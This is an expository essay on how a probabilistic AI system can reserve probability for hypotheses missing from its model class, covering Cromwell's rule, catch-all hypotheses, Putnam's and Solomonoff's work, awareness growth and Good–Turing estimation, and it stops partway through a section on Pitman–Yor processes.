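# Reserving probability for hypotheses outside an AI system's model class

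## What it means for the truth to lie outside a model class

A system that learns by updating probabilities starts with a set of possible explanations and assigns each a probability. Data shift probability towards the explanations that predicted them well, but never to an explanation outside the set. If the true explanation is missing, the system may become nearly certain of a false one, and more data of the same sort can make it more certain still. Statisticians and philosophers have argued over this problem since at least the 1950s. Their best-known remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true.

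A *hypothesis* here is a statement specific enough to give every possible observation a probability. For example, "The coin lands heads 70% of the time, independently on each toss" is a hypothesis, but "The coin is biased" is too vague to be one. A system's *model class* is the set of hypotheses it can express and update on. The class is *misspecified* when it does not contain the process that produces the data.

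### Bayes' theorem and the food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the difficulty with a food safety inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for a dangerous strain of Salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfectly reliable, and that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it ignores them. All five strips come out positive.

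Before the test she has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so each gets a *prior* probability of one half. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data she observed, here 0.01⁵ or 0.2⁵. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once she has taken the data into account:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis on the list, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in this case. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

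| Infection rate | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000003 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 |

The inspector is now almost certain that the kitchen ignores the precautions. Yet that hypothesis gave her data a probability of only about 3 in 10,000. Dividing by P(E) hides this low probability, because a posterior compares a hypothesis only with the others on the list. The better explanation is that the strips were contaminated and would turn positive on any dish. That hypothesis gives the five positives a probability of 1, which is 3,125 times the likelihood of the 20% hypothesis. If she had given it a prior of only 1 in 1,000 and split the rest evenly, its posterior would have been about 86%.

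### Priors of zero and Cromwell's rule

She gave it nothing, and in the arithmetic an absent hypothesis behaves exactly like one with a prior of zero. Put P(H) = 0 into the theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

If the prior is 0, the posterior is 0 however large the likelihood is. A prior of 1 cannot change either, because P(E) then equals P(E | H) and the posterior is again 1. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) illustrates this with someone who is absolutely sure that Jupiter has no moons. They may see no point in looking through the telescope, and if they do look, they will probably dismiss the little bright spots as an optical illusion.

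The standard safeguard is Cromwell's rule. *Logical Induction* (2016) states it as the rule that a reasoner should assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised giving even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, because if you give it zero, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese will not change your mind. Even if the inspector had given contaminated strips a prior that small, the ninth positive in a row would have made them the leading hypothesis, at about 80%.

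The ordinary axioms of probability allow priors of zero, so a reasoner can follow Bayes' theorem exactly and never learn that a hypothesis it assigned zero is true. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) therefore goes too far in presenting the rule as a consequence of coherent updating. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, more cautiously calls zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable" and proposes strengthening the Bayesian scheme.

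The rule helps only with hypotheses that somebody has written down. The inspector followed it for both of hers by giving each a prior of one half. But she broke it by letting the two priors add up to 1, which made her certain of a false empirical claim, that the infection rate is either 1% or 20%. A reasoner can check every hypothesis on a list for a prior of zero and never notice this error, since the missing hypothesis isn't on the list. Thinking of the hypothesis later doesn't help a standard Bayesian either. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that, for such a reasoner, a hypothesis formulated after the start has a prior of 0 and a posterior that stays at 0.

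### Three kinds of ignorance

The inspector does not know which of her two infection rates is right. This is ignorance *within the list*, and she can handle it entirely with Bayes' theorem.

She also doesn't know *what she will observe next*. Suppose she identifies the bacteria on each dish instead of using strips. The next dish may carry a strain she hasn't seen before. The probability that the next observation belongs to a category not seen so far is called the *missing mass*. A single hypothesis can specify this probability. If it gives each dish a 5% chance of carrying an unseen strain and one turns up, that is consistent with the hypothesis.

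Not knowing *whether any listed hypothesis is true* is a different problem, and new categories are a poor guide to it. The five positive strips contained no new category, because "positive" was always a possible result, but they still pointed to an explanation she had left out.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of this last kind in a 1959 debate, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Somebody asks for the melting point of californium. A list of temperatures doesn't cover every possibility, though it appears to, because californium might pass straight from solid to gas or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' theorem will still turn thermometer readings into a posterior over melting points, but that posterior is conditional on there being a melting point, and the calculation leaves out the probability that there is none.

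The others present disagreed about how much this matters. George Barnard held that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data, because someone with more imagination or knowledge may think of another. Lindley saw no difficulty. He said that a posterior gives the probabilities of the suggested hypotheses, assuming there is nothing new, and that if a brilliant new one appears tomorrow, "we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then be zero one day and something else the next. Lindley answered that it would start with some small ε set aside for other hypotheses. Barnard still objected that a probability of one third that a penny is fair, calculated against one set of alternatives, need not be comparable with a probability of one third for another penny, calculated against a different set. Egon Pearson suspected that people start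 out knowing their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

Lindley is right mathematically, but Barnard's worry becomes serious when someone has to act. I. J. Good suggested making a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails. An inspector who closes a restaurant cannot retroactively cancel the closure if her list of hypotheses was incomplete.

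### Why the class cannot simply be made large enough

An obvious response is to include every hypothesis in the model class. A theorem supports this approach. If a countable model class contains the true hypothesis, and that hypothesis has a positive prior, the learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. When the true hypothesis is missing, Sterkenburg and de Heide note, the learner's beliefs may remain inaccurate forever. Lindley also considered a scientist whose world includes everything known and unknown, and who would therefore never need to rethink it, but he judged this to be rarely practicable. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a stronger result that holds even for a machine with unlimited time and memory.

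Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how far a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. His essay, reprinted in *Mathematics, Matter and Method* (1979), argues that no such definition can be adequate. In a radio talk given the year the essay first appeared, he argued that there cannot be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, by Sterkenburg, reduces the argument to two conflicting demands. The method must eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every pattern that some program could print out, and it must itself be computable, or nobody could use it.

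Let the data be a sequence of zeros and ones. Any model class with priors on it yields a *predictor*, a rule that takes the bits so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. It does so by averaging the forecasts of its hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. Given any computable predictor, the following procedure builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far (at the start, on none).
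2. If it gives the next bit a probability of less than one half of being 1, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Add that bit to the sequence and go back to step 1.

The sequence is computable, since the predictor is computable and the procedure only runs it and outputs the opposite of its prediction. But the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it does no better than a coin toss even though the sequence is deterministic.

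The sequence therefore had a prior of zero. Suppose the class contained it with a prior of 1 in 1,000. The predictor would then have to assign a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to any opening stretch of the sequence. But by construction it assigns the first ten bits at most (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which contradicts this. Any smaller positive prior leads to the same contradiction after more bits.

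The sequence can be simple. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that for a predictor that always gives a probability of one half, the procedure produces only zeros. Laplace's rule of succession is a more sophisticated predictor. After *n* bits containing *k* ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being 1. Its probabilities begin ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, so the procedure produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and continues alternating indefinitely. The rule learns only frequencies and has no hypothesis for this obvious pattern.

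If we add the defeating sequence to the class, the enlarged class yields a new computable predictor, which has its own defeating sequence. Each further addition has the same result.

Putnam imagined a law under which the prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap replied that such patterns do not matter, because no physicist would seriously consider one. He has a point about practice, since a deployed system is unlikely to encounter the one sequence built to defeat it, and the inspector's mistake had nothing to do with computability. But the proof shows that no class is so large that nobody needs to ask what it leaves out. Putnam preferred a method that accepts the first proposed hypothesis that has survived all the data, and so finds the truth if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this moves the problem elsewhere, since any specific version of the method, with its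 source of proposals fixed, is in the same position as a Bayesian with a fixed class.

### Solomonoff prediction and Neth's dilemma

Another option is to drop the requirement that the predictor be computable. There are only countably many programs, so in principle one can give every computable process, random or not, a positive prior and predict with the resulting mixture. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that on any data, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of a process with prior *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*), which is ten bits in total for a prior of 1 in 1,024. By Putnam's argument, no program can run this mixture.

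Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, comes nearer to something usable. Take a universal computer U, one that can imitate any other, and feed it random bits as its program. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string *b* is roughly the chance that U's output begins with *b*:

λ(*b*) = sum of 2^(−length of *r*), over all minimal programs *r* that make U print a string beginning with *b*

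"Minimal" means that no shorter opening part of *r* would suffice. A 20-bit program adds about one in a million to the sum and a 30-bit program about one in a billion, so strings with short descriptions get higher probability. With probability 1, the resulting predictions converge on the true probabilities for any computable process. The prior is not computable, but a program can approach λ(*b*) from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer. The predictions are ratios of such values and can't be approached from below in this way. Approximations to them eventually converge, but any given step can make an approximation less accurate.

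Neth argues that the usual answers to two standard complaints about the proposal are incompatible. The first complaint is that the prior depends on the choice of U. After ten zeros, the prior for an ordinary machine makes another zero more likely, while the prior for a contrived machine, on which "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter program, makes a one more likely. Defenders answer that any two Solomonoff priors agree on which events have probability zero, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins their predictions merge as data accumulate. The second complaint is that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders answer that a computable approximation is good enough.

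But a computable approximation is a computable predictor, so it gives probability zero to its own defeating sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that at least one of the two must then give positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that some computable patterns never occur, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. A defender might say that the uncomputable prior is the system's real belief and the approximation only a tool for reporting it, but Neth doubts that a physical machine could have such a prior in any sense that affects what it does.

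Sterkenburg is more critical of approximation as a goal in his later paper. With a suitable choice of U, any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so advice to approximate it says little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible. Every learning method that can actually run, including deep neural networks, makes restrictive assumptions, and he thinks it is better to study which data those assumptions suit.

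## Giving a catch-all hypothesis a prior and a likelihood

A system that has to work with a limited list of hypotheses can add a *catch-all hypothesis* for whatever the list leaves out. The probability it gives the catch-all is the *reserve*. With a reserve, the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to less than 1, as Cromwell's rule requires, and a hypothesis that somebody thinks of later can take its prior probability from the reserve. But Bayes' theorem needs a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't specify either.

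### Shimony, Earman and the open-minded Bayesian

The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the term "catch-all" in 1970. He held that probabilities in science are degrees of belief, tempered by a requirement to stay open-minded. Following Putnam, he thought that scientists should reason about the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed and add new ones as they come in. The catch-all covers everything else, and Shimony advised against giving it a number. In his view, each investigation sets up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", and the rules of probability apply inside it (quoted in de Canson 2024, *The Nature of Awareness Growth*).

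John Earman, another philosopher of science, described in 1992 how a newly proposed theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all, taking some of its probability while the older theories keep theirs. He was not satisfied with this picture, because each new theory leaves less probability for the next, so a late one may start with too little to compete. He also doubted that splitting the catch-all could describe a scientific revolution, where the new theory is radically unlike any before it.

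Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized the idea in a system they call open-minded Bayesianism. They define the catch-all as the set of all probability distributions over the possible observations that no listed hypothesis covers. In the food inspector's case, this set includes the infection rates other than 1% and 20%. It also includes processes in which the result for one dish depends on the result for the previous one, because independence is one of the assumptions she may have to give up.

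The catch-all is too large a set to determine a probability for five positive strips, so by the definition used here it is not really a hypothesis. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called it a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning in name only.

### The vocal and silent versions

Wenmackers and Romeijn's *vocal* version writes a symbol wherever a number is missing. Let τ be the reserve and *x* the catch-all's likelihood. The listed hypotheses share what is left after the reserve:

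P(Hᵢ) = (1 − τ) × P(Hᵢ | list)

Here P(Hᵢ | list) is the prior that Hᵢ would have if the true hypothesis were certain to be on the list, which is one half for each of the inspector's two. The probability of the evidence gains a term:

P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + τ × *x*

Bayes' theorem still applies, but every posterior now has unknowns in its denominator. The unknowns cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses, so she can still say that the 20% infection rate is now 3.2 million times as probable as the 1% rate, but she can't say whether either is probable. Even if she sets the reserve at 1%, the catch-all's posterior could be anything from 0 to 98%, depending on where *x* lies between 0 and 1.

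When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, its prior *p* comes out of the reserve:

τ(new) = τ(old) − *p*

The old priors stay the same. The inspector assigns *p* as though she had done so at the start, then applies Bayes' theorem to all the data she already has. The five positive strips therefore count in favour of contamination, even though she thought of it only after seeing them. Wenmackers and Romeijn designed the system to allow this. It answers the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Someone who has already updated on some evidence cannot change any probability by updating on it again, yet scientists treat known facts as support for new theories.

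The *silent* version leaves out τ and *x* altogether. Every probability is conditional on the truth being on the current list, so updating on data is the same as for an ordinary Bayesian. When a new hypothesis arrives, the reasoner chooses a posterior *q* for it and scales down the others:

P(Hᵢ | new list) = (1 − *q*) × P(Hᵢ | old list)

This is simpler, but nothing restricts *q*, and Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that the old data may not influence it. They recommend a hybrid, in which the reasoner is silent while the list stays the same and vocal when it changes.

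In their own treatment of the example, the inspector retroactively gives all three hypotheses equal priors. A reserve of definite size may be too small for that. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that a new hypothesis can have the same prior as each of *N* equally probable old ones only if the reserve was larger than 1/(*N* + 1), which is one third here. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's worry about shrinking priors by giving τ no value, and suggest that a humble reasoner may imagine it very close to 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide reply that a reserve limits how much probability new hypotheses can take only if it has some definite size, known or unknown.

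### The inspector with a reserve of 1%

A system that has to output probabilities needs numbers for both symbols. Suppose the inspector reserves 1% and splits the remaining 99% evenly. Five strips can give 32 different sequences of results, and she lets the catch-all give each of them the same probability, so *x* = 1/32. Prior times likelihood is then:

- catch-all: 0.01 × 1/32 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁴
- 20% infection rate: 0.495 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴

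The 1% infection rate contributes almost nothing, so the catch-all's posterior is about 66%. She was practically certain that the kitchen ignores the precautions when she had no reserve, but now she thinks it more likely than not that her list is missing something. If she had reserved only 0.1%, the catch-all's posterior would be about 16%.

The value of *x* matters as much as the size of the reserve, because the catch-all's posterior depends only on the ratio of τ × *x* to the corresponding total for the listed hypotheses. If she spreads the catch-all evenly over all infection rates from 0% to 100%, instead of over the 32 sequences, *x* becomes 1/6, the average probability of five positives. A reserve of 1% then gives the catch-all a posterior of 91%. Past experience may help her choose the reserve, as the next section explains, but neither value of *x* is obviously right.

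Now it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, and she gives that hypothesis half of the 1% reserve. The other half stays in the catch-all, which still has a likelihood of 1/32.

| Posterior after five positives | Reserve of 0.1% | Reserve of 1% | Reserve of 1%, half of it given to contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% infection rate | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
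| 20% infection rate | 84% | 34% | 3% |
| Contaminated strips | not listed | not listed | 94% |
| Catch-all | 16% | 66% | 3% |

The posterior for contaminated strips is now 94%, which is inconsistent with the catch-all's earlier posterior of 66%, because contamination was part of the catch-all from the beginning and a part can't be more probable than the whole. The mistake was setting *x*, the catch-all's average likelihood, to 1/32. If half of the catch-all's prior belonged to a hypothesis that predicted the data with certainty, the average was at least 1/2. With the correct average, about 0.52, the catch-all's posterior would have been 97% before she divided it. If the average really was 1/32, then contamination had at most 1/32 of the catch-all's prior, or about 0.03% overall, and its posterior could not exceed 66%.

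This conflict does not arise in Wenmackers and Romeijn's formulas, because τ × *x* for the old catch-all is defined as the sum of the corresponding terms for the new hypothesis and the new catch-all, and nobody has given it a number beforehand. A working system needs a number, so its value for *x* is a guess about hypotheses that nobody has formulated. Formulating one of them can show that the guess was badly wrong. The designer can then either cap the new hypothesis's prior so that the old guess remains true, or recompute everything from the original data. If the designer recomputes, the 66% was a provisional warning that the list was probably incomplete, and nobody should have relied on it as a precise probability.

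### Overfitted hypotheses and the loss of convergence

A Bayesian reasoner is guaranteed to converge when its list of hypotheses is fixed and contains the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether this guarantee still holds when the list can grow. It does if only finitely many hypotheses are added after the true one, because the reasoner is an ordinary Bayesian after the last addition. If hypotheses keep being added forever, all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions can fail to converge.

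The silent version fails most easily. Suppose a process produces a 1 with probability 90%, and the true hypothesis is already on the list. New hypotheses keep arriving, each implying that the next bit will certainly be 0. The reasoner can give each one a posterior of 20% when it arrives. Each time, the forecast for a 0 is at least 20% when it should be 10%.

A fixed reserve looks like a remedy, since all future hypotheses must then share a limited amount of prior probability. But a small prior can still become a large posterior. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 99%, and the reserve is 1%. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis tailored to the data. It gives a probability of 1 to exactly the 20 results that have occurred, and a probability of 90% to heads on the next toss. It takes half of the reserve. Prior times likelihood is:

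- tailored hypothesis: 0.005 × 1 = 0.005
- fair coin: 0.99 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000094

The tailored hypothesis is ahead by about 5,300 to 1, and the forecast for the next toss is almost 90% heads. Later, somebody proposes another hypothesis tailored to all the tosses so far. It can take only half of what remains in the reserve, but each additional toss doubles the advantage of a perfect fit over a fair coin, so waiting one toss longer makes up for a prior half the size. This can continue forever, in which case the forecasts never settle at 50%, even though the true hypothesis was on the list throughout. Later hypotheses get too much probability in this example, not too little as Earman feared.

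Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is a *forward-looking* reasoner with a fixed reserve. It also sets the likelihood of a new hypothesis on the old data equal to the probability that the reasoner itself gave those data as they came in. The new hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior, and can gain probability only by predicting later data better than the other hypotheses. The idea comes from online learning theory, where an algorithm can treat a forecaster who joins late as having agreed with the combined forecast until then.

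This works because it limits how much the arrival of new hypotheses can reduce the true hypothesis's share. If a new hypothesis enters with posterior *q*, the share of every older one is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In the coin example, *q* was close to 1 each time, so the product of these factors falls to zero. Under the forward-looking rule, *q* is the new hypothesis's prior relative to the enlarged list, so the factors telescope and their product never falls below 1 − τ. With a reserve of 1%, all the hypotheses that ever arrive can together take at most 1% of the true hypothesis's share. The reasoner therefore always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of their true probability, which is enough for convergence by Blackwell and Dubins' theorem. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove the result for forecasts of the next observation and conjecture, without proof, that it extends to events arbitrarily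 far ahead.

The drawback is that old data can no longer support a new hypothesis, and Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their system mainly to allow that. The inspector had given five positives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the contaminated-strips hypothesis receives that likelihood instead of its own, which is 1. It starts at 0.5%, with the 20% infection rate at 99.5%. Contamination becomes the more probable hypothesis only after four more positive dishes, when it reaches about 76%. That may be acceptable if the inspector can order more food, but an investigator with a single accident to explain cannot collect more data.

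The rule also treats two different kinds of hypothesis alike. Anyone could have written down "the strips turn positive on any dish" before the first test, whereas the tailored coin hypothesis has to list the results it explains. A prior that falls with description length, like Solomonoff's, would distinguish them. Spelling out 20 arbitrary tosses takes about 20 bits, and a prior of 2⁻²⁰ roughly cancels the gain from fitting them perfectly. Such a prior depends on the description language, and Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule has the advantage of avoiding this dependence.

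Their counterexample also assumes a reasoner that accepts every proposal. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists usually look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly. They leave open how a test for bad fit would affect convergence (a later section covers such tests).

### The charge that catch-alls are defective

Several philosophers question whether we can assign a catch-all any probability. Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of this probability. The decision theorist Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could assign one, given that we know nothing about the possibilities we are unaware of. In de Canson's reconstruction, they argue that we can't tell how the evidence bears on a catch-all because we don't know its content. They conclude that we can't give it a probability and should reject any theory that requires us to.

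De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Someone given a wrapped book might have heard of novels and poetry collections but never of short stories. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have abandoned has reason to expect that nobody has formulated the correct theory yet.

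She also doubts that catch-alls differ from other hypotheses in being hard to understand. A layperson who hears that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else may understand none of the three. Many ordinary hypotheses are also just as hard to assess. The recipient of the book may have no idea whether it is more likely to be a novel or poetry, but may be fairly confident that it is neither. If Bayesians had to avoid every proposition whose probability is hard to judge, they would give up much of what they study.

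De Canson also argues that standard probability theory already requires a catch-all. Anyone who assigns probabilities to A and to B must also assign one to "neither A nor B". If A and B do not cover every possibility, "neither" is a catch-all, and it needs a probability even if nobody ever has a new idea. In her view, learning of a new possibility always means dividing an old one more finely. Someone who hears of short stories for the first time splits "something else" into short stories and whatever remains, just as someone who hears of prose poems for the first time splits "poetry".

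This is a convincing defence of giving the catch-all a prior, but it is less help in choosing the likelihood. An inspector might know from experience that one investigation in a hundred goes wrong in some way she had not anticipated. That would justify a reserve of 1%, but she would still not know whether to choose 1/32 or 1/6 for the probability of five positives. De Canson suggests that giving the catch-all a range of probabilities deserves study. If *x* has no limits, though, the range may be as unhelpful as the 0 to 98% above.

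### Reverse Bayesianism

When a new hypothesis draws its prior from the reserve, the ratios between the old hypotheses' priors do not change. Economists and philosophers have studied whether these ratios should stay fixed under *awareness growth*, which means considering a possibility for the first time. Awareness growth also matters for AI agents that commit to a plan early. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that such an agent's prior may lack important hypotheses, and that the agent may later discover a consideration that would have changed the commitment.

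*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) derives the rule from axioms about rational choice. In its model, a state of the world specifies what outcome each available action would have, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. If somebody discovers a third outcome, there are nine states, and the axioms imply that the old states lose probability to the five new ones in proportion to what they had. For example, if each old state had 25% and the new states receive 20% in total, each old state falls to 20%. The rule gets its name because it does the opposite of ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes states and scales up the rest.

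The agent in that model never expects a discovery. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility, so that the model can represent fear of the unknown or excitement about it. If each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect, there are nine possible states, five of which involve something unforeseen. The model excludes bets that nobody could settle, so a bet can promise "whatever we discover" only in those five states.

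In this model, a discovery can also make further surprises seem less likely, equally likely or more likely. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. But the rule for drawing on the reserve shrinks it with each new hypothesis. A system that follows this rule would need a separate reason to enlarge the reserve after a discovery like that of DNA's structure.

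Two counterexamples in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) show that no simple rule about ratios works in general. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 50%. Then you realize there may be another tenant. If every old ratio must stay the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The sensible response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and let "a tenant is singing" become more probable than "the landlord is singing".

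The other example has the same formal structure but needs the opposite response. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 50% each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Learning about a design on the back of a coin should not make heads less likely, so you should keep heads and tails equal and take Stonehenge's probability from the lion alone. If you instead kept "heads" and "lion" equal, as you did with the landlord and Bob, you might end up with 40% for heads, 40% for the lion and 20% for Stonehenge.

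Mahtani concludes that the old probabilities don't contain enough information to determine the new ones. She thinks the new ones depend on your attitude towards possibilities you had not consciously considered. For example, another tenant would barely surprise you in what looks like shared accommodation, but would astonish you in a small flat where you have often stayed.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give a different kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when they claimed to be working late, and you become convinced the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered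 both.

A defender of fixed ratios could divide such cases into two steps, where awareness first grows without changing the ratios and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to cause the second one. Roussos (2024) divides the process differently in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, arguing that we first need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes, and then a rule for extending probabilities to the new set. There may be no single rule for this. Richard Pettigrew found that standard arguments for Bayesian updating agree about how to respond to new evidence but support different rules for new possibilities.

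Steele and Stefánsson accept that fixed ratios may be defensible for mutually exclusive scientific theories, which is the case Wenmackers and Romeijn had in mind. But people often want to know about something broader than the listed hypotheses. The inspector wants to know whether the kitchen ignores the precautions. At first she treats this as the same question as whether the infection rate is 20% and the strips work. Once she considers contamination, she can no longer treat them as the same. If the strips turn positive on any dish, a positive result is no evidence about the kitchen, and her probability that it ignores the precautions should return to one half.

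With the figures in the last column of the table, contamination has 94%, split equally between a kitchen that ignores the precautions and one that follows them. Adding the 3% for the original 20% hypothesis gives a total of 50% that the kitchen ignores the precautions and 47% that it follows them, with the remaining 3% in the catch-all. The two original hypotheses are still in a ratio of 3.2 million to 1, as the rule requires, but the evidence against the kitchen has almost disappeared. A system that had stored only its conclusion about the kitchen, and scaled it down to make room for the new hypothesis, would still give odds of millions to one that the kitchen ignores the precautions. To get the right answer, it has to record which assumptions each probability depended on.

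## Estimating how much probability to reserve

A system can't compute with a catch-all hypothesis until someone sets the size of the reserve. In the food inspector's case, the choice between 0.1% and 1% determined which hypothesis was most probable. A designer can estimate the size from how often new things have been appearing, from how often similar conclusions have proved wrong, or from expert judgement.

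### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the inspector's office has identified the bacteria on 1,000 dishes and found 120 strains, 40 of which appeared only once. In this example, the missing mass is the chance that the next dish carries a new strain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out in the 1940s how to estimate it from the share of observations whose category occurred exactly once, which here is 40/1,000, or 4%.

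This works because the order of testing was arbitrary, so any dish could have been last. Forty of the 1,000 dishes have a strain that appears in none of the other 999, and each of those 40 would have brought a new strain if the office had tested it last.

The algebra is short. Let a category have probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent observations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass, summed over all categories, is

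E[missing mass] = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that the category occurs exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over the categories and dividing by *n* gives

E[share occurring once] = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*) in each term. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 dishes. The argument holds no matter how common each strain is.

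A single sample can still mislead. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the missing mass exceeds the estimate by no more than

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/*n*)

and falls short of it by no more than that plus 1/*n*. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 16 percentage points, so the office can only be sure that the missing mass is somewhere between 0 and 20%. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 255,000 dishes.

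That guarantee is pessimistic. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*. For 1,000 observations, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points. Even Chebyshev's inequality, a crude way to turn a typical error into a guarantee, then gives a 95% margin of 11 points.

Bubeck and his coauthors wanted to find dangerous failures in a power grid by drawing scenarios from several sources, and had to decide which source to try next. Their algorithm ranks the sources by the Good–Turing estimate plus a margin, because a source with few draws may look exhausted just by chance. Someone setting a reserve could use the upper end of the range for the same reason.

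These margins limit the absolute error. When the missing mass is tiny, the relative error matters more, such as whether the estimate is wrong by a factor of two or a thousand, and this is harder to limit. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian that no estimator gets the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass right for every distribution, even with unlimited data. The Good–Turing estimate can also be exactly zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. For example, all five of the inspector's strips were positive, so no result occurred exactly once and the estimated chance of a new result is zero.

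The estimate is also used well outside ecology and codebreaking. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered in a later section, builds on it to bound how often a language model makes things up.

### Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes

A Bayesian can get a similar number from a prior over the probabilities of infinitely many categories, most of which nobody has seen. Statisticians call this approach *Bayesian nonparametrics*. The simplest such prior is the *Dirichlet process*. After *n* observations, it gives the next one these probabilities:

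- a new category: α/(α + *n*)
- an old category that has occurred *m* times: *m*/(α + *n*)

The parameter α acts like a count of imaginary past observations that were all new. With α = 35, the chance of a new strain is 35/1,035, or 3.4%. This value is reasonable for these data because it gives an expected total of about 119 strains on 1,000 dishes, and the office found 120.

The formula ignores how varied the data were. With α fixed, the chance of a new strain would still be 3.4% if all 1,000 dishes had carried the same one. The *Pitman–Yor process* corrects this by subtracting a discount σ, between 0 and 1, from the count of every category seen so far and moving the total to the unseen ones. If the data contain *k* categories, the probabilities become:

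- a new category: (θ + σ*k*)/(θ + *n*)
- an old category that has occurred *m* times: (*m* − σ)/(θ + *n*)

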